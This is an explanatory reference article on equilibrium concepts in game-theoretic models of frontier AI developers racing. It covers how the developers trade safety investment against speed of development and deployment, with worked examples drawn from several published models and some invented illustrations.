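# Equilibrium concepts for games among AI developers choosing safety investment and deployment

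## What do the developers choose, and what makes an outcome stable?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. It applies to the handful of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Each company decides how much money, staff and computing power to spend on making its systems safe, how fast to raise their capabilities, and when to release them. A company may lose customers and standing to a rival if it takes more care, and may endanger everyone, including its rivals, if it takes less.

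Predicting what AI developers will do, or whether an arrangement among them would last, requires a rule for deciding which outcomes are stable, meaning that no one would upset them. Game theorists call such a rule a solution concept. The best known is Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. Researchers have since devised others for games that unfold over time, players who act in groups, and players who look several moves ahead. Two solution concepts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same developers with the same incentives, because they are based on different assumptions about what the players can do and foresee.

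### The parts of the game

*Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) described a game by its players, a finite set of strategies for each of them, and a payment to every player for each combination of strategies. Later work keeps this structure, but strategies may range over a continuum, such as any speed between zero and full, and the payments, which economists call payoffs, may include anything a player cares about.

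The players are AI developers, and the models treat each company as a single decision-maker with a single aim. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit, so a disaster hurts them only by ending their profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted society's losses. A developer whose leaders fear catastrophe for its own sake is therefore playing a different game, even with the same products and rivals, so an analyst has to specify the payoffs before asking which outcome is stable.

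What the developers choose varies more from model to model. In an early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the probability that this AI works without disaster equals that team's safety level. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), each of two firms chooses whether to deploy its technology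 in the first of two periods or wait for the second.

A developer can choose its safety spending and its speed of development separately, and can increase both. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research, while safety research takes a fixed 5 per cent. In an illustrative scenario, the labs put 50 per cent into capability research and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. When Gan raises the safety share to 25 per cent for every lab, the labs put all their remaining compute, 75 per cent, into capability research, because more safety work makes speed less dangerous and so more attractive. The risk falls only to 53.6 per cent. These figures rest on assumed inputs and do not describe any actual lab.

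A strategy is the number or date a player picks if the game is played once, and a complete plan if it is played over time. Fudenberg and Koh define such a plan as a rule that sets a firm's speed at every date, given everything that has publicly happened until then. An example is "Pause as long as the other firm pauses, and race if it races." Gan's labs cannot make such a threat because each settles on one constant research share.

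In most of these models, payoffs combine a prize for leading with a risk of disaster that any one developer can create and all of them bear. In Gan's model, a single lab wins the prize, and a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55 per cent, compared with one third when all three are level. Choi and colleagues give the first firm to deploy a larger share of the market, partly because early users supply data for improving the system and find it costly to switch later. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line, and a firm's profit at any moment rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 for building a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams and runs from 0 (no team minds who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

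*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a two-player game in which the hazard is private rather than common. A player who often chooses unsafe development and then wins the race risks a setback that affects only that player. This gives a careless developer more reason to take care than a common hazard would, because others bear part of the damage from a common hazard.

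The remaining part is information, meaning what each player knows when it chooses. Armstrong and colleagues solve their model for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Fudenberg and Koh examine a version in which a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys them. Players may also be uncertain about the technology itself. In the model by Choi and colleagues, firms do not know whether their own systems are safe. Beta testing gives them an imperfect signal, and deployment reveals the truth to the whole market.

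### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff when it takes the others' choices as given. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no single player gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Everyone, in other words, is playing a best response to everyone else. In symbols, write aᵢ for the choice of player i, a₋ᵢ for the choices of all the others, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The choices form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative b open to it,

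uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ).

Gan's racing share is an equilibrium in this sense: when two of the labs each put half their computing power into capability research, the third does best by doing the same. Gan set the strength of the contest for the prize so that this share would be the equilibrium, so the 50 per cent is not a forecast.

The definition describes a resting point but not how the players reach it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest one route, a ratchet in which each team cuts its safety precautions slightly, the others respond by cutting theirs, and this continues until no team gains from a further cut. They add that the process may stop at a very high level of danger.

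An outcome can be stable even if no developer likes it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

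### Three developers, careful or fast

The following example and its numbers are made up for this reference, not taken from data or a published model. Three developers each choose once, at the same time, whether to be careful or fast. Each careful developer adds 2 to every developer's payoff, including its own, but also subtracts 3 from its own. So if *k* developers are careful, each careful one receives 2*k* − 3 and each fast one receives 2*k*.

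| Number of careful developers | Payoff to each careful one | Payoff to each fast one | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | – | 9 |

If the other two developers are both careful, a developer gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If only one of them is careful, the payoffs are 2 and 1, and if neither is, they are 0 and −1. Being fast is always better by 1, because a developer's own care adds 2 to its payoff but subtracts 3. In game theory terms, fast strictly dominates careful. Being fast is therefore each developer's only best response, so all-fast is the only Nash equilibrium.

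All three nevertheless prefer the outcome in which everyone is careful. If they start there and reconsider one at a time, the first to switch raises its payoff from 3 to 4, the second from 1 to 2, and the last from −1 to 0. Each switch benefits the developer that makes it, but all three end up with a payoff of 0, which is 3 less than they started with.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Moving from all-fast to all-careful is one because it raises every payoff from 0 to 3. Moving from all-fast to two careful developers and one fast one is another, with payoffs of 1, 1 and 4, so a Pareto improvement need not be fair. UChicago Harris describes the race in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as a "classic collective-action problem", in which a safer race can "leave all participants better off" but competitive pressure makes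 it hard for any company to slow down alone.

An externality is an effect of one party's choice on others that the party does not count when it chooses. In the example, a careful developer gives 2 to each of its two rivals and receives nothing in return. If it counted those 4 along with its own 2, care would return 6 for a cost of 3, and it would choose to be careful. Gan uses "hazard externality" for a similar gap, in which a lab that speeds up raises the danger for all the labs but counts only its own share of the extra danger. Choi and colleagues use "harm externality" for the gap between the harm to society and the part of it for which the firm is liable. Gan's externality falls on the other labs, which are players in the game, while the one in Choi and colleagues' model falls on the public, which is not. A Pareto improvement among the developers can therefore still leave the public with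 more risk than it would accept, and Gan notes that the best common pace for the labs need not be the best one for society.

The cost of 3 could be money or computing power spent on safety, but the same table also fits a contest for position. Suppose that each developer's care lowers the common hazard by an amount worth 1 to everybody, but also shifts an advantage worth 1 from the careful developer to each of its two rivals. A developer that is careful alone gets 1 − 2 = −1, and each rival gets 1 + 1 = 2, as in the table. When all three are careful, the advantages cancel out and each gets 3. On this reading, a developer loses by being careful only because the others may not follow. Gan's contest for the prize has the same property, since only differences in arrival dates affect a lab's odds, so nobody's odds would change if every lab arrived a month earlier.

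The example resembles the experimental race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where the unsafe choice also strictly dominates the safe one in each round, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma. But two unsafe players in that game don't harm each other within the round, whereas the three developers in the example are all worse off when they all move fast. The example is also harsher than some published models, because no level of danger would make a developer slow down out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that when the hazard is high enough, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race regardless.

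Frontier developers are few, so each can affect the whole outcome. In Gan's scenario, if one of three labs slows to the best common pace, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. With so few developers, groups of two or three could also realistically form. In September 2026, a single voluntary agreement on safety controls, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covered Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia.

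### Who moves together, how far they look, and what binds them

All-fast is a Nash equilibrium partly because the definition covers only changes by one player, with the other players' strategies held fixed and no binding promises among them. Solution concepts differ on all three points.

Whether an outcome is stable depends on which developers can change course together. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, based his theory on "the absence of coalitions", a coalition being a group of players who choose their actions together. Each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". He contrasted this with the earlier theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which analysed the coalitions that players could form. In the example, when all developers are fast, one that turns careful alone falls from 0 to −1, while two that turn careful together rise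 from 0 to 1 each. All-fast is therefore stable if developers can only change course alone, but a pair can improve on it if pairs can act together.

Whether an outcome is stable can depend on how far ahead the developers look. A developer applying Nash's test to all-careful considers only its own switch to fast, which would give it 4 instead of 3. A developer that looked further ahead might notice that the other two would then each gain by turning fast as well, and that if both did, it would finish with 0, which is worse than the 3 it already has. Looking further ahead is useful only if the others can see the switch and respond to it. In the example, all three choose once and at the same time, so no developer can react to another's switch and these later steps don't matter.

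The pair that moved from 0 to 1 may not stay there, because each member could collect 2 by going back to being fast. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten described non-cooperative game theory as the study of situations in which the parties cannot make binding agreements. A binding agreement is one that the parties cannot break, or that carries a penalty large enough to stop them from breaking it. Cooperation is still possible without one, but it has to be "self-enforced", as Econlib's *John F. Nash* puts it, so keeping the promise must be in each player's own interest when the time comes. In the example, keeping the promise is never in a developer's interest, because breaking it gains the developer 1 whether or not the others keep theirs. Developers have made public pledges and have at times paused work, but Gan points out that the September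 accord sets no penalties, so any care it adds would have to be self-enforced.

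## How much safety does Nash equilibrium predict when each developer chooses once?

In the three-developer example, Nash equilibrium predicts that no developer will be careful, because being fast gives each a higher payoff whatever the others do. Real developers have more than two options. One that can choose any level of safety or speed will usually cut its precautions until its loss from a further small cut would equal its gain. The published models differ in which gains and losses they include, and their predictions range from complete safety to none.

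### Two teams that both want to finish first

Armstrong and colleagues published their model as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a ceiling µ, with all values equally likely. A team's safety level, which is at most 1, is subtracted from its capability in the race, so a team can make up a gap of at most 1 by dropping all its precautions. This seldom changes the winner if µ is 10, but nearly always can if µ is 0.1. A higher µ therefore means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

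Suppose that there are two teams, that neither knows even its own capability, and that both choose the safety level *s*. Each wins half the time. If one team now lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its payoff changes in two ways:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A rival's success is worth less to it than its own by *e*, the enmity between the teams. Either AI works with probability *s*, so winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, and the gain is ε*se*/µ.
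- In the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The loss is ε/2.

Gain and loss are equal when *se*/µ = 1/2, which gives

*s* = µ/(2*e*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium, and disaster follows half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, a one-half chance of winning times a one-half chance that the AI works. If one team drops to 0.4 while the other stays at 0.5, it wins 59.5 per cent of the time, but its payoff falls to 0.238. If it goes up to 0.6 instead, it wins 40.5 per cent of the time and its payoff falls to 0.243. Both teams would get 0.5 if both were completely safe, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either team could then raise its payoff to 0.536 by cutting its safety to 0.9.

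Enmity makes a large difference. At *e* = 0.5, the same two teams choose complete safety, because losing to a rival whose AI works is only half as bad as a disaster. But as µ approaches 0, the equilibrium level of safety falls toward zero.

### More teams and more information

With *n* teams, the formula becomes *s* = µ/(*en*). Each team wins less often, so it has less to lose from building an unsafe AI, but a small safety cut of ε still raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. With five teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent.

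These results assume that teams do not know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an organisation may know its staff and resources well without knowing how hard AI is to build. They then let each team learn its own capability *x* but not the others'. The solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player knows its own private facts and assigns probabilities to its rivals'. Each team now chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. For two teams with *e* = 1, the safety level is half the team's capability.

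If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must go below *s* − Δ, so it can expect at most *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest safety level at which the runner-up has no reason to compete. With *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

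The table applies their formulas to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Ceiling µ | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Knowing only one's own capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing everyone's, depending on enmity and on how much skill matters. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because a disaster requires every team to be weak, which is less likely with five.

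The information result does not justify secrecy in general. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement would need. In their model, a team can use what it learns only to adjust a single safety choice. When firms can respond to each other over time, secrecy can have the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

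### A fixed pool of resources

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety. The industry as a whole moves faster, and the risk of doom once AGI arrives is higher.

It can be rational for firms above the critical market size to race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's payoff is −10 if there is a catastrophe, 6 if it wins without one, and 0 otherwise. Two rivals are already racing, with a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, so a third firm that stays out expects −5. If it joins, the risk rises to 55 per cent and its chance of winning is one third. Reaching AGI is then worth 0.45 × 6 − 0.55 × 10 = −2.8 to it, and losing is worth −5.5. Joining therefore has an expected payoff of −4.6, which is better than −5.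 The firm would prefer that nobody raced, but it can't stop its rivals.

Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend more on safety as well as capability. Limits on computing power, a common policy proposal, could therefore do harm in such a market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may call for regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds every firm relieves it of the pressure to keep up.

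### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan compares racing among three labs with a common rule, meaning the single research share that maximises the labs' joint payoff. The comparison covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, it lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6 per cent.

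Racing is faster for two reasons, which Gan separates by looking at what one more month of delay is worth. Delay gives safety research time to catch up, which lowers the hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe summed over the period. Let *V* be this reduction for one extra month. A racing lab weighs three things:

- Arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25 per cent of its payoff, because the lab prefers earlier rewards to later ones.
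- It also improves the lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, which is worth another 2.5 per cent.
- Against this, it adds *V* to the hazard from the lab's own system, but each lab accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so the cost to the lab is *V*/3.

The lab stops speeding up when *V*/3 = 2.75, so *V* is about 8.3 per cent. The common rule slows all three labs together, so it counts the whole of *V*. It also ignores the odds of winning, because some lab gets the prize at any pace. It therefore keeps slowing the labs down until *V* has fallen to 0.25 per cent. In Gan's notation, with *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a contest sensitivity κ (how strongly the odds depend on arriving early) and a prize share π (the prize as a fraction of what the labs have at stake), the racing condition is

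*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan can then remove the contest alone, by awarding the prize through a lottery that ignores arrival dates, or the hazard externality alone, by making each lab count all the hazard that its own research adds.

| Case | *V* at which labs stop slowing down (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, both causes present | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
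| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule, neither cause | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, so the contest seems to explain 91 per cent of the reduction. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6, which is only 39 per cent of the reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every reward for speed were three times as large, so the contest's 2.5 per cent becomes 7.5. The contest therefore has no single true share of the reduction. Averaging over both orders gives 65 per cent, but this is a convention for dividing a joint effect.

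The common rule in this calculation also nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06 per cent of compute. Progress continues mainly because the labs' total computing power doubles every six months. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best share for capability research is 7.7 per cent, and the risk is still 47 per cent.

Gan finds that an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, would have the same effect as the common rule. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the labs together, so each would weigh the whole hazard. Actual releases come late and leave some research private, which restores part of the incentive to race. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

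### What Gan assumed and what Gan measured

The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. So does the figure that determines how much safety research achieves, which is a 40 per cent risk when outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed the discount rate, the growth of compute, the value of the prize, and the shares of compute spent on capability research (50 per cent) and safety research (5 per cent). The contest's strength was fitted to the 50 per cent share, so it adds no independent evidence.

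If labs do put half their compute into capability research despite such a risk, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain that choice, so there must be some other reward for speed. The calculation does not show how large that reward is in the real market.

The result also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. At a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the contest's average share of the gap drops to 44 per cent, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the risk is below about 11.8 per cent, no contest, however strong, makes 50 per cent an equilibrium. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that the figure should be higher for a full-speed takeoff. The calibration also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months.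 If the contest's strength stays at its baseline value, labs still race in these short takeoffs, and faster than before. The direction of Gan's result is therefore more robust than its exact percentages.

### The most reckless player and the number of rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every player ends up with a working technology and chooses how tightly to restrict it. If the least restricted technology crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and a player with a less restricted technology is more likely to win.

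In any equilibrium without randomised choices, all players choose equally strict restrictions, even if they value winning very differently. The danger depends only on the loosest player's restrictions, so a stricter player gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, and it does better by loosening to match. Whether a common level is an equilibrium depends only on the player that values winning most, because that player is the first to gain from loosening further.

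In Polborn's worked example, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to how loose the players' restrictions are. Two rivals accept a risk of about 7 per cent if a technology that is 10 per cent stronger multiplies a player's odds against a rival by 1.3, and about 42 per cent if it multiplies them by 17. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Abandoning all restrictions is always an equilibrium too, because a player who alone stays strict lowers its own odds without making anyone safer.

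Polborn finds that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two rivals, as long as the prize is worth no more than the harm from a catastrophe. In the more decisive contest, the risk falls from 42 per cent with two rivals to 32 per cent with five. This is because a small advantage is less likely to beat four opponents than one, while the harm a player suffers in a catastrophe hardly changes with the number of players. Gan instead reports that the risk rises with the number of labs, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

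The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what a new developer adds. In Polborn's model, a newcomer that is as lax as the existing developers adds no danger. In Gan's main version, adding labs leaves the industry's total hazard at a given pace unchanged, but each lab takes a smaller part of it into account. Gan also tries a version in which every lab adds a full hazard of its own. Individual labs may then slow down as rivals enter, as Polborn predicts, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan computed, from one lab to five. So a merger of two developers would reduce danger if their systems could fail independently, and might increase it if they share the same unknown threshold. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result also depends on what newcomers add, since in their model more firms divide a fixed pool of resources.

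### When a model provider moves first

For many AI products, one company (the provider) builds a general-purpose model and another (the specialist) adapts it for a use such as medical screening or customer service. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), the provider chooses its safety investment first, anticipating how the specialist will respond, and the specialist then adds to it.

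Laufer and colleagues find that a weak safety standard for specialists alone can make the final product less safe. Suppose that the provider and the specialist split revenue equally, that each unit of safety brings in 2 in revenue, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.8, the provider can choose to add nothing, because the specialist will still find it worthwhile to meet the standard by itself. The provider's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.8, while safety falls from 1 to 0.8. They also find that suitable standards for both companies avoid this problem and can leave both better off.

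In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) adds competition among the adapting firms and does not find the backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the simpler cost function in the earlier model. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, since its fees capture only part of the benefit. Competition can favour safety when accidents mainly hurt the firm that causes them. Tsoy's model covers harms such as toxic output and bad advice but excludes catastrophic risk, so it doesn't contradict the racing models.

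### What the prediction takes for granted

In a Nash equilibrium, each developer has correct beliefs about what the others will do. If the two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 each wrongly believe that the other has chosen a safety level of 0.3, each does best by choosing 0.43 instead of the equilibrium 0.5. These mistaken beliefs alone raise the risk of disaster from 50 to 57 per cent. The gradual ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe could correct such errors by letting the teams watch each other, but they could then also respond to each other, so they would no longer be playing a game where each chooses once.

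A team gains by cutting its safety from 1 to 0.9 only because Nash equilibrium holds its rival's safety at 1. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that questions of observing rivals and coordinating over time do not arise in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add market structure to the same static game. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, and Gan acknowledges that the equilibrium speed could change if leads were visible or strategies varied over time.

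The two teams would double their payoffs by moving together from 0.5 to complete safety, but Nash equilibrium considers only changes that one team makes alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams out of a dangerous equilibrium. Gan's common rule is a joint move of this kind. In that model, a voluntary pledge to follow the rule would fail because each lab could still gain by speeding up while the others followed it.

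## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma, or can caution also be an equilibrium?

Commentators often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer everyone cooperating to everyone defecting. The three-developer example is a prisoner's dilemma, so all-careful is not an equilibrium there. A modest change in the payoffs can make all-careful an equilibrium as well. Whether it is one depends on how each developer ranks the possible outcomes, which depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

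### Four payoffs, five games

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast. Game theorists write R for a player's payoff when both are careful and P for its payoff when both are fast. T is the payoff to a fast player whose rival is careful, and S is the payoff to a careful player whose rival is fast. Both being careful is a Nash equilibrium if R is at least T, and both being fast is one if P is at least S.

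| Game | Order of payoffs | Belief about AI risk that produces it | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | A race hurts everyone, but each developer gains more by getting ahead than it loses from the danger it adds. | Both fast |
| Stag hunt, or assurance game | R > T > P > S | Even one fast developer creates more danger than winning is worth, but once a rival is fast, holding back prevents little of that danger. | Both careful; both fast |
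| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One fast developer is a tolerable risk, but two are so dangerous that losing the race is better than joining it. | One careful, one fast |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | The danger is so small that both developers prefer a race to shared caution. | Both fast |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Going fast adds more danger than it is worth, whatever the rival does. | Both careful |

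*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. But the same contest can be a different type of game depending on its risks. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), two players can each set off recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design. If the risks they create add up, a risk level of 1/4 makes going ahead beneficial, 3/4 produces a prisoner's dilemma, and 3/2 makes going ahead harmful even to the player that does it. If the risks do not add up, a level of 3/2 produces a stag hunt instead.

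These results follow if, for example, going ahead is worth 1 to the player that does it and the risk lowers both players' payoffs by the stated amount. If that amount is 3/2, a player that goes ahead alone ends up with −1/2, so it would rather not start. If its rival has already gone ahead and a second attempt adds no danger, the player gains 1 by going ahead too.

A race can also change from one type of game to another as risk accumulates. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a single round is a deadlock (T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1, S = 0.6), in which both players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by the probability of avoiding a setback. Once the risk of a setback exceeds about 13 per cent, both would do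 better if both were safe, and the race becomes a social dilemma.

### Three developers and a bonus for unanimous care

Suppose that in the three-developer example, part of the danger disappears only if all three are careful, and that removing it is worth an extra 2 to each developer. Each then gets 5 instead of 3 when all are careful, and no other payoff changes. A developer that switches to fast while the other two stay careful still gets 4, so it now loses by switching. All-careful is therefore a Nash equilibrium. All-fast remains one too, because a developer that switches to careful alone still gets −1 instead of 0.

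The best choice now depends on what a developer expects of its rivals. Being careful always costs it 1 on balance, and it brings the extra 2 only if both rivals are careful too. If each rival is independently careful with probability *p*, both are careful with probability *p*², so care pays when

2*p*² > 1,

which means that *p* must exceed about 0.71. A developer that is 70 per cent confident in each rival should therefore be fast, even though it would prefer that all three were careful. With four rivals instead of two, it would need to be 84 per cent confident in each.

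Harsanyi and Selten proposed two criteria for choosing among several equilibria, a problem known as equilibrium selection. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that gives every player more, which here is all-careful, with 5 each against 0. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium whose strategies are safer for a player unsure of what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two options, this can be tested by assuming that the rival is equally likely to choose either option. If each of the two rivals here is careful with probability one half, both are careful only a quarter of the time, so the bonus adds 0.5 on average, less than the 1 a developer loses by being careful. Risk dominance therefore selects all-fast, and would select all-careful only if the bonus were above 4.

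The two criteria recommend opposite outcomes, and real developers may not follow either one. If developers can talk before they choose, coalition-proof equilibrium is another way to select between the outcomes. In Fudenberg and Koh's dynamic model, racing and pacing are also both equilibria when the hazard is intermediate.

### Two countries and a shared cost

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated strategy. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same strategy, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which stands for the added risk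 of catastrophe.

A country that accelerates against a baseline rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, mutual baseline is also an equilibrium, and both countries prefer it to mutual acceleration. The model allows for either game, despite the report's title.

Their result depends on *c* being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival accelerates, a country adds no danger by accelerating too, so accelerating is always the best response to acceleration. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a higher cost when both countries accelerate would change the game. The table shows how, using an invented case with A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.25, where the gain from accelerating is 2.

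| Cost if one accelerates | Cost if both do | Both baseline | Accelerating alone | Baseline alone | Both accelerated | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | Chicken |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Harmony |

Abraham and colleagues consider the game of chicken unrealistic for AGI. They argue that it would require a country that does not accelerate to be more likely to come first than a rival that does. It would also require either that second place be worth more than first or that acceleration bring society a net benefit. But if the danger grows with the number of racers, chicken requires none of these conditions. Their case for neglecting chicken therefore depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger.

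They also consider the returns that countries earn from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. Suppose each country commits to one strategy and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. Mutual baseline then becomes an equilibrium in the table's prisoner's dilemma if each country earns at least 0.11 more per round from it than from accelerating alone. A small commercial reward for caution could therefore be enough to make caution an equilibrium if AGI is still some way off.

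### Rivalry with no disaster in the payoff

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the AI arms race between nations is a prisoner's dilemma, and they apply similar reasoning to AI labs. Each side's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. Safety work slows capability growth, so a side that pauses alone falls behind. In equilibrium, both sides cut safety to the minimum.

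The payoff formula doesn't include disaster, so no level of danger could change this conclusion. More capability always helps the side that has it, which makes racing the best choice by construction. Catalini and colleagues justify the emphasis on relative capability by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate threat, while misalignment is a prospective risk. Their argument therefore applies to players who give catastrophe little weight, but we can't infer from it that players who fear catastrophe would also race.

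The formula does not always produce a prisoner's dilemma either. Mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint only if ψ is above 1, meaning that a side minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. Suppose that a fast side reaches a capability of 2 and a careful side reaches 1. With ψ = 2, each side gets −2 if both are fast and −1 if both are careful, so both would be better off with restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With ψ = 0.5, each gets 1 if both are fast and 0.5 if both are careful, so the game is a deadlock, in which both are better off racing.

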